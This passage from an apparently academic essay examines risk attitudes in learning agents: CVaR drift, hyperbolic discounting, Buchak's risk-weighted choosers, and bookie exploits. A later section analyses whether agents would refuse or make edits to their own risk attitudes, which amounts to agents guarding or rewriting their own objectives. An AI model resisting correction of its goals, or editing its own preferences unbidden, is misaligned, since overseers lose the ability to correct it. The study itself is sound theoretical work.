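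Moghimi and colleagues prove that this drift is general. If the utility curve is smooth and steadily rising, rewards are bounded and discount weights shrink fast enough, an agent that keeps its original objective ends up choosing almost as a risk-neutral agent would. Under CVaR, by contrast, once an agent's stock is high enough, no later result can bring the stock below the threshold, so the agent becomes indifferent to everything that follows. An observer who met either agent late in its life might conclude that it had lost its caution, even though it was still following its original preferences.

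Discounting also affects how much risk is worth taking. In one example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent on a grid heads for one of six targets, which differ in distance and risk. They combine three attitudes to risk, one neutral and two cautious, with exponential and hyperbolic discounting, and each of the six combinations has a different best target. Hyperbolic discounting penalises the first few steps of delay heavily and later ones much less. Switching to it from exponential discounting makes the neutral agent choose a nearer target but makes both cautious agents choose a further one.

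Hyperbolic discounting is a well-known source of preference reversals. Someone may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. On 50 Atari games, Moghimi and colleagues compared agents that followed one hyperbolic objective throughout with agents that reset it at every step. The agents that kept one objective did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. This suggests that inconsistency can hurt performance, but the comparison concerned impatience and doesn't show what effect a reversal over risk would have.

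Research on exponential utility with discounting is still limited, as *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes. It aims to find the best policy among those that stay the same over time, which gives up the changing utilities that the original ranking requires.

### Buchak's agents over time

Buchak's cautious agents reverse their plans too. Suppose a draw pays 11 nine times in ten, plus an extra 0.01 if the agent has chosen the sure 5 over the gamble. Otherwise, the agent gets whichever of the two it chose. An agent that squares probabilities values the safe choice at 9.87 and the risky one at 9.93, so it prefers the risky one. But it would prefer the safe choice once it learned the result of the draw, whatever that was. If the draw had paid, the safe choice would bring the extra 0.01, and if it hadn't, the agent would get a sure 5 instead of a gamble it values at only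 2.75.

In a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Rachael Briggs (2015) describes two ways to exploit an agent like this. In the first, a bookie lets the agent make the risky choice, tells it the result of the draw, and then offers to switch it to the safe choice for a fee of, say, 0.005. The agent pays whatever the result, so it ends up with the safe choice minus the fee, though it could have made the safe choice for free at the start. In the second, the bookie will announce the result before the agent chooses unless the agent pays for silence. The agent foresees that hearing the result would make it choose safely, which it doesn't now want to do, so it will pay up to about 0.06 not to hear it. Whatever the result, the agent would have done better to keep its money, hear the news and make the risky choice anyway.

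As Briggs reports, Buchak answers that the two schemes assume different kinds of chooser. The first works only on a naive chooser, who takes whatever next step looks best without asking whether it will follow the rest of the plan. Buchak agrees that this is a poor way to choose. The second works on a sophisticated chooser, who predicts its own later choices and does the best it can given them. Buchak denies that this chooser makes a mistake. It decides first whether to pay and later what to choose, never both together, so the better sequence was not really available. Neither scheme works on a resolute chooser, who settles on a plan at the start and sticks to it.

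These types also describe learning agents. The common algorithms that Zhou and colleagues criticise produce sophisticated choosers, which take their own later caution as given. Agents that keep a fixed threshold are resolute choosers.

Buchak's defence of the sophisticated chooser is reasonable for someone who can't control what they will later want. Briggs still considers it a drawback that the theory may endorse acts that together form a dominated sequence, one that another sequence beats in every case. The defence also depends on the agent being unable to bind itself, since only its own later attitude prevents it from following the better sequence. If it could edit that attitude without giving anything up, the better sequence would be available, and it would have good reason to make itself resolute.

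### Offering an agent a different attitude

The agent in the coin example would make such an edit. Before the toss, it would sacrifice up to about 0.05 to have its fraction set to 0.90 if the coin lands heads. After the coin lands heads, it would sacrifice up to 0.21 to have the fraction set back to 0.95. It is protecting its attitude to risk both times, but the fraction it chooses depends on whether it acts before or after the toss.

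We can make a similar offer to the four cautious agents compared earlier. Each can become risk neutral before choosing between the sure 5 and the gamble, and it judges the offer by its current attitude to risk and its current estimates. The last column assumes that the agent faces 100 such choices in a row and that only the total matters.

| Agent | One choice | One choice, after hearing the odds | 100 choices, after hearing the odds |
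|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | Refuses | Refuses | Gains nothing |
| Dislike of luck | Refuses | Refuses | Gains nothing |
| Squared probabilities | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Unequal learning rates | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

All four agents refuse at first, because a neutral successor would gamble and each agent values the gamble at less than 5. Even the agent whose caution is an error refuses, because it judges the correction using its mistaken estimate of 3.67. It accepts only after it is told the odds and can see that the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The test can therefore expose an error only if the agent has another source of information about what it is estimating.

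On the orthodox view, an agent should protect its caution like any other desire, because a successor with a straighter utility curve would pursue different ends. It also has no reason to change its attitude to risk before the 100 choices, because if it keeps track of its total, it already gambles whenever that serves its desires.

A desire about chances should be equally well protected, but the agent has to remember the chances it has taken. Consider the agent that counts any return as 1.5 units worse if luck decides it. Before the coin toss, luck is involved whatever the agent does, so it plans to gamble after heads for the higher average. If it then forgets the toss, it will value the sure 5 at 5 and the gamble at 4, and abandon the plan. If it still counts the toss as luck, it will value the 5 at 3.5 and the gamble at 4, and keep to the plan. Stefánsson and Bradley's theory favours still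 counting the toss, because they hold that a chance can matter after the outcome is known.

If caution is a way of pursuing ends, the agent has no reason to protect it for its own sake. It will usually stay cautious anyway, because it evaluates every proposal cautiously, including a proposal to become less cautious. The exception is the series of 100 gambles, which the agent, using its squaring function, favours only as a package. It would therefore make itself risk-neutral about single gambles, because it would then do better by its own cautious standard.

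These results had to be calculated because the agents in the studies above cannot choose to replace their own risk measures. But they show a weakness in the test. An ordinary reinforcement learner would also refuse to become cautious, because its average return would fall from 5.5 to 5. It protects averaging as firmly as the square-root agent protects its curve, because each agent judges the change by the standard it already uses, yet averaging is not one of the ordinary learner's final ends.

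### Unstable wants

Even if an attitude to risk undermines an agent's plans, it may still be something the agent really wants. Suppose someone resolves every morning to go to bed early, but stays up every evening because they enjoy talking to their friends. This pattern may well be irrational, and the person might pay to be rid of it. But they could still value their friends' company for its own sake and be right about how pleasant it is.

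The same applies to caution. The coin example gives an agent a good reason either to avoid CVaR or to commit to a plan before it starts, but this is a criticism of the attitude's consistency over time. Showing that safety isn't one of the agent's final ends would require evidence that the agent seeks safety only as a means to other things, or that its caution would disappear once it had accurate estimates.

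A stable attitude to risk isn't necessarily part of what an agent ultimately wants, either. The learner with unequal learning rates values later states before earlier ones, much as the step-by-step agents do. Once its estimates have settled, it always does what it planned, even though its caution comes from an estimate that is too low.
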